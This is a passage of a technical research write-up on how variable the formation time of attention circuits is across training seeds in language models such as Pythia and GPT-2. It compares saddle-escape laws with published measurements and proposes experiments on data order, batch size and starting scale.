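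*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) crossed five sets of starting weights with three data orders. Because the range of results grows with the number of runs, the paper compared three of each. Neither factor affected accuracy on data like the training data, but both affected accuracy on a different kind of data by similar amounts. In a plurality of cases, changing one factor moved that accuracy by at least 10%, and the largest differences exceeded 90%.

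When one factor changes and the other stays fixed, the range includes the effect of their interaction, so the equal ranges don't mean that the weights and the data act independently. The noisy escape law suggests that this interaction could account for the largest part of the range. The experiment also measured accuracy at the end of training, not when a circuit formed.

Other suites with many seeds are less useful. In Zhao and colleagues' addition runs, a single seed fixes both the starting weights and the data shuffling. Van der Wal and colleagues describe the MultiBERTs, 25 runs of the language model BERT, of which only five have intermediate checkpoints. Fehlauer and colleagues found that those five have no checkpoints between step 0 and step 20,000. BERT also reads text in both directions, so its circuits may develop differently.

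Van der Wal and colleagues also mention ten runs of Llama-2-7B with different initial seeds, trained on 210 billion tokens. The developers of those runs analysed 21 checkpoints but haven't released them. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced, they are 10 billion tokens apart, which is too far apart to tell when induction heads form. The ten GPT-2 runs have 600 checkpoints each, which are much closer together, but van der Wal and colleagues don't mention separate seeds for weights and data.

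### When a run's date becomes fixed

Forking a training run could show how early the circuit's formation time is settled. The experimenter saves the run partway through its plateau, then trains several copies from that point, each with a different data order. If the copies form the circuit at nearly the same step, the formation time was already fixed at the fork.

Under the law with constant pushes, this should happen early in most runs. In the worked example, 1/λ is 200 steps. If the copies separate at step 0, their dates have a typical standard deviation of 209 steps. If they separate at step 400, less than a third of the way through the plateau, only 2% of the noise variance is still to come, and the standard deviation falls to about 90 steps. Most of this remaining spread comes from a minority of runs that are still very close to the saddle when the copies separate. For half of all runs,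 the standard deviation is below about 30 steps.

When noise varies the growth rate instead, its effect on timing keeps accumulating until the loss falls. In the example with m = 0.02, the standard deviation of formation time is about 165 steps if the copies separate at the start and about 140 if they separate at step 400. Forking can therefore distinguish the two kinds of noise, which a list of formation times can't do reliably.

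Sahasrabudhe's measurements suggest a check that takes less compute. During the plateau, shuffling the selectors between examples began to raise the loss before the loss fell, on average by about half the waiting time. A researcher could record when both events happen in many runs. If the time when shuffling starts to raise the loss closely predicts the time when the loss falls, little randomness enters between them. Sahasrabudhe's main measurements used one seed per condition, so they can't show whether it does.

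### Batch size as a test

Larger batches reduce gradient noise, but under the law with constant pushes, the standard deviation of T across ordinary seeds is 1.11/λ at any batch size. Comparing the spread at different batch sizes therefore would not measure the effect of the noise. In the worked example, quadrupling the batch would cut the noise variance to a quarter and lengthen the mean plateau by about 47 steps, or 3%, but the spread would stay at 222 steps.

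The test works better if all the runs share their starting weights. Quadrupling the batch size would then reduce the typical standard deviation from 209 steps to 179, and a batch 16 times larger would reduce it to 139. Even these differences would take dozens of runs to measure. The results would also vary with the starting weights, so the experiment would need several sets of runs, each with its own starting weights.

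Batch size also changes the typical plateau for reasons unrelated to gradient noise. These changes can be large, as Sahasrabudhe's sweep with K = 20 and a fixed learning rate shows.

| Batch size | Steps until the loss fell | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23,200 | 742,000 |
| 64 | 7,200 | 461,000 |
| 128 | 3,200 | 410,000 |
| 256 | 1,600 | 410,000 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 512,000 |

At a fixed learning rate, gradient flow predicts the same number of steps for every batch size. The law with constant pushes predicts slightly fewer steps for small batches, because more noise helps a run leave the saddle. The measured number rose 23-fold as the batch shrank. Counting examples instead of steps makes the effect much smaller, but it also changes the question, because a larger batch processes more text per step whether or not noise matters.

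The optimiser may be part of the explanation. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, including its noise. If noise makes up most of the gradient, the random part of an update stays about the same size whatever the batch size B, while the useful part grows with √B. A batch 16 times larger would then make the escape take a quarter as many steps, a much smaller effect than Sahasrabudhe's 23-fold difference. The predicted B^(−0.5) scaling is closer to the rule that Aoyama and colleagues fitted for induction heads, in which the number of updates falls as B^(−0.37).

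Sahasrabudhe proposes another reason why noise might delay escape. Earlier theoretical work found that batch noise acts mainly along directions in which the loss curves steeply, while the way out of this saddle is very shallow. Most of the noise would then move the weights without helping them leave. Noise that varies the growth rate would also delay escape, so a delay alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

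Developers often change other settings along with the batch size. If they raise the learning rate in proportion, η/B and s² stay constant, so the larger batch doesn't reduce the noise in the escape law. If they keep the total amount of text constant, training has fewer steps, and a warm-up of fixed length takes up a larger share of them.

Adding artificial noise to the gradient would avoid most of these problems, because the batch size, learning rate and data could stay the same. Sahasrabudhe suggests noise of equal strength in every direction, which would also test whether the direction of the noise matters. With Adam, the added noise would still shrink the useful part of each update. The cleanest experiment would therefore use plain gradient steps, the same starting weights and many noise seeds.

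## Whether the predicted spread matches the language models

The escape laws give the length of a plateau in gradient-flow time, which is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, but researchers date circuits by training step. Comparing the two requires converting one scale into the other. The scales differ most at the start of training, while the learning rate is still rising, which is when Pythia's first specialised heads form.

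### From gradient-flow time to training steps

Pythia's learning rate rises in a straight line over the first 1,430 steps, then falls along a cosine curve. If its peak is η, the rate at step k of the rise is ηk/1,430, and the time elapsed is

t = η(1 + 2 + … + k)/1,430 ≈ ηk²/2,860

Time grows as the square of the step number, so a small relative difference in time corresponds to one half as large in steps. A coefficient of variation of 15% in time becomes about 7.5% in steps, or a standard deviation of about 90 steps for a circuit that typically forms at step 1,200.

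By this formula, the learning rates for the first 16 steps of a run add up to less than a tenth of the peak rate. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that such small learning rates may explain why the similarity between Pythia seeds hardly changes at first.

The compression soon disappears after warm-up. At step 10,000, a spread of 15% in time is still 14% in steps. Late in training the schedule has the opposite effect, because less time passes per step as the learning rate falls. If the rate ends at a tenth of its peak, the step count grows by a factor of 2.9 between step 50,000 and the last step, but the elapsed time grows by a factor of only about 1.7.

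These conversions are only a rough guide, because Pythia's optimiser, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. If gradients had no noise, every weight would move at nearly the same speed however small its gradient, and a small random start would barely affect the timing. If noise makes up most of the gradient, Adam divides by a nearly constant number, so growth is still exponential but at a different rate.

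### Predictions and measurements side by side

Under the two-weight law, a plateau lengthens with the logarithm of c/σ, where c is the size at which the plateau ends and σ is the typical starting amplitude. Under the three-weight law with equal starts, it lengthens in proportion to 1/σ. The table gives predictions for a single head in gradient-flow time, with randomness only in the starting weights.

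| | Two-weight law | Three-weight law, equal starts | Simple heads in language models | Single-prompt tasks in Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 8 to 21%, for c/σ from a million down to 100 | Undefined | 2 to 15% in steps for induction heads, three seeds per setting | No number published |
| Slowest of ten runs compared with the fastest | Typically 1.5 times as long | Typically 22 times as long | Less than twice as many steps in nine Pythia-14M runs | Wide scatter, no number published |
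| Slow tail | Short | Very long | Too few runs to tell | Long, but cut off by the end of training |
| Runs that never succeed | Almost none | Some, in any training run of fixed length | None of 18 GPT-2 runs or 36 Pythia runs | None of 20 for digit copying at 160M and 410M, some at smaller sizes |
| Larger models | Slightly earlier if they have more heads | Earlier and much less varied if they have more heads | No clear effect for induction heads, earlier onset for previous-token heads | Earlier on average, with more successes |
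| Which head takes the role | Any head in a layer, with equal chance | Any head in a layer, with equal chance | Layer varies between seeds, no count by head | No comparison between seeds |

Missing numbers limit the comparison. Trott plots a date for every Pythia seed, as do Baherwani and colleagues, but neither paper prints the values. Trott links to a repository with the data and code, though any onset calculated from them would still depend on Trott's sparse checkpoints. The only printed estimates of spread for induction heads are the three-seed figures from Aoyama and colleagues.

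### Early heads and the logarithmic law

The square rule doesn't apply to Aoyama and colleagues' models, because their warm-up lasted only 1% of training and their induction heads formed afterwards. Converting steps to time still changes the spread slightly. With 16 sequences of 64 tokens per step, warm-up lasted almost 10,000 steps and the heads formed at about step 20,300, so a spread of 14% in steps corresponds to about 18% in time. With the largest batches, the heads formed more than two fifths of the way through training, when the learning rate was already falling, so a spread of 8% in steps corresponds to about 6% in time.

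After this correction, the six settings have spreads between 2% and 18%. Each spread is a standard deviation estimated from only three runs, which is so imprecise that all six settings could have the same underlying spread. Pooling the settings gives an estimate of about 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 19%. That is well within the range the two-weight law predicts.

Under the two-weight law, the relative spread should also be the same in every setting. Changing the batch size or context length may change the growth rate λ, but λ cancels out of the coefficient of variation, which depends only on c/σ. Across the six settings, the average formation time varies 25-fold in steps, and the standard deviation varies from about 50 steps to 2,800. A constant relative spread fits these figures much better than a constant standard deviation in steps. This only weakly supports the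 law, because any process that multiplies the typical time by a random factor would give the same result.

The three-weight law with equal starts predicts too much spread. For one head, it predicts a standard deviation of 1.11 in the natural logarithm of the formation time, ten times the pooled estimate. Competition between 16 heads would reduce this to about 0.2, still at or above the top of the confidence interval.

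The result is similar for Pythia's previous-token heads. In all nine of the 14M runs that Rivière and Trott examined, the largest change in attention fell between steps 1,000 and 2,000. In gradient-flow time, step 2,000 is 3.7 times as late as step 1,000. Under the two-weight law with c/σ = 1,000 and a suitable median, practically every run would fall in this interval. Under the three-weight law for a single head, at most 55% of runs would, so all nine would fall there in only about one in 200 such experiments. If four heads compete, that chance rises to about one in three, so these nine runs rule out only the single-head version of the three-weight law.

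*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) makes a less direct comparison by tracking susceptibilities through four training runs with different seeds. Susceptibilities measure how closely each head is linked to the model's loss on particular kinds of token. The curves had much the same shape in every run, and those for induction patterns were highly regular. Most of the difference between seeds appeared only after the heads had begun to specialise. The comparison does not include formation times, and the paper's main analysis covers only the first seed closely.

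The narrow spread of simple heads is therefore equally compatible with the logarithmic law and with the theory of Zucchet and colleagues. In that theory, uniform attention gives learning a constant push from the start, and the length of the plateau hardly depends on the starting weights. If that theory is right, the 11% would have to come mostly from something other than the starting weights, such as data order or error in reading dates off a coarse grid.

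### Failures and wide scatter on single prompts

The scatter and failures in Baherwani and colleagues' results do not look like the two-weight law. For a task with a median formation time of step 50,000, c/σ = 1,000 and a learning rate that falls to a tenth of its peak, the law predicts that only about 0.3% of runs would still be on the plateau at step 143,000. But failures appeared among just ten runs at the smaller sizes.

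Under the three-weight law for a single head, about 30% of runs in the same example would stay on the plateau, and the successful runs would be widely scattered. But a Pythia model has many heads, and if 16 of them compete, the share of runs that fail drops to about 1%. Batch noise would shorten the longest plateaus further. Starting weights and a single saddle could explain the failures only if just one or two heads were capable of learning the task, but Baherwani and colleagues found that the jump in a run's prediction depended on many heads together.

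Competition between solutions is another possible cause. In Nguyen and Reddy's small transformers, runs failed when memorisation came first, but the successful ones mostly learned early, whereas Pythia's successes are spread throughout training. Their theory also implies that failure should be unusual in natural text, where some words are common and most are rare. The network never finishes memorising the rare words, so some error always remains for the attention head to reduce, and learning can be slow but shouldn't stop.

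A shortage of capacity could stop a model from learning to copy the digits, and small models fail more often. But capacity alone can't explain why some seeds of a small Pythia model learn to copy them and others of the same size don't. When capacity is short, success could depend on which other skills a run has already used it for.

The most plausible explanation is that the loss landscape around the remaining task differs between runs by the time they learn it. Near the first saddle, every seed of a model has the same growth rate λ. After tens of thousands of steps, each run has its own heads and earlier solutions, so λ can differ between runs. A run with half the λ of another has a plateau about twice as long from the same starting amplitude.

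Such a late plateau may be very different from the first one, as indirect object identification shows. In the run that Baherwani and colleagues illustrate, one head at the end of the prompt attended strongly to "John", the wrong name, just before the model learned the task, and mostly to "Mary" afterwards. Training had to correct an existing pattern rather than build one from near-uniform attention, so the head's weights at step 0 are probably of little use for predicting how long that took.

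A series of ordinary plateaus isn't enough to produce the scatter. If a task needed four independent stages of equal average length, each with a spread of 15%, the total would vary by only 7.5%, because short stages would partly offset long ones. To produce the scatter, a shared cause would have to make the stages within a run tend to be short together or long together.

All of this is consistent with gradient flow in general, since the equation still determines each run's path from its starting weights, and that path may lead different seeds to very different saddles. But the escape laws are unsuitable for these tasks because they treat λ as common to all seeds.

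### Which head takes the role

The heads in a layer are interchangeable, and their starting weights come from the same random distribution, so over many seeds each head in a layer of 12 should become the main previous-token head equally often. This holds for gradient flow under either escape law and for training with batch noise.

This symmetry doesn't extend to layers. Across all four model sizes, heads in later layers attended less to the preceding token on average. To explain the split between layers 3 and 4 in Pythia-14M, Trott suggests that training may have several "attractors", or stable outcomes, for previous-token heads. None of the solved models predicts how often each outcome should occur, since most have only one layer of attention.

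Theory leads us to expect the winning head to vary, but this variation doesn't show which theory is right. Comparing runs that share their starting weights could. Under gradient flow, the same head must win in every such run, whatever the data order. With strong early noise, the winner would change from run to run, and two runs would agree by chance only about one time in 12 if the winning head's layer was already settled.

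The three Pythia-160M data-seed runs make this test possible because they keep the original starting weights but change the data order. The twofold gap between checkpoints isn't a problem here, since any checkpoint soon after formation shows which head won. If the same head won in all three runs and the original, that would be good evidence that the starting weights settle the outcome. A different winner in any of them would show that early batches can overturn the initial ranking, but not that they change the date by much.

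### What a narrow spread can prove

The strongest objection to the match between early heads and the logarithmic law is that the law is too flexible. It has three adjustable quantities, λ, c and σ, while the data provide little more than a mean and a standard deviation. We can choose λ to match the standard deviation and then c/σ to match the mean, so the law can fit almost any narrow spread. The pooled estimate of 11% corresponds to a c/σ of about 9,000, but its confidence interval corresponds to values from about 200 to 400,000.

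Quite different models also predict about the same spread. One is a layer of linear attention with eight competing heads of 96 dimensions, the proportions of Aoyama and colleagues' smallest model. If the value, key and query weights all start at independent random values, the three-weight equations predict a spread of about 10%, with no adjustable quantities. This prediction is as close to the measurements as the two-weight law's, even though this model can't form an induction circuit.

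The freedom has limits. One of Aoyama and colleagues' settings had a measured spread of only 2%. If that figure were accurate, the starting amplitude would have to be about 10²⁴ times smaller than the final one, which is absurd for one growing direction. Three seeds and coarsely spaced checkpoints are too little evidence for such a small value, but a 2% spread among 50 runs with closely spaced checkpoints would be strong evidence against the simple law. A defender could then say that many directions grow together and average out, but this adds another adjustable quantity.

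The better reply is that the law also determines how timing changes when an experimenter changes the starting weights. If the starting amplitude is ten times smaller, the mean plateau length rises by 2.30/λ and the standard deviation stays at 1.11/λ, so the mean rises by 2.1 standard deviations whatever the values of λ and c. The competing explanations make different predictions for the same experiment.

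| Explanation | Typical plateau with a starting amplitude ten times smaller | Spread between seeds, in time |
|---|---|---|
| Two-weight law | Longer by 2.1 standard deviations | Unchanged |
| Three-weight law, equal starts | Ten times longer | Ten times wider |
| Constant push from uniform attention | Almost unchanged | About ten times narrower |
| Early batch noise larger than the random start | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

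In a language model, the experiment would have to shrink only the query and key weights of the relevant heads, because shrinking every weight would also change how fast the model learns word frequencies and everything else it learns before the circuit forms. The third row applies only if the push is large compared with the random start.

Comparing models with different numbers of heads provides another test. If heads compete and have the same growth rate, then under the two-weight law the middle half of formation times should be about a quarter as wide with 16 heads as with one. The width should roughly halve between 16 heads and 384, the numbers in Aoyama and colleagues' smallest and largest GPT-2 models. Detecting that halving would take about 30 runs of each model.

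Existing evidence on whether timing varies less in larger models is indirect and conflicting. The two studies here did not use measures of when a circuit forms. Trott compared pairs of models of different sizes and found that previous-token attention developed along more similar curves when both models were larger. But in the training maps of van der Wal and colleagues, the 410M runs varied most in when they first changed state.

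No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested these predictions in language-model pretraining. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) comes closest, varying the starting scale along with the optimiser, batch size, learning rate, depth and seed. It used image classifiers small enough to train many times, and it notes that controlled studies of language models don't replace a sweep of this kind. PolyPythias, the largest set of repeated runs in which anyone has timed these heads, used the same hyperparameters for every seed of a given size, so it can't show the effect of a smaller starting scale.
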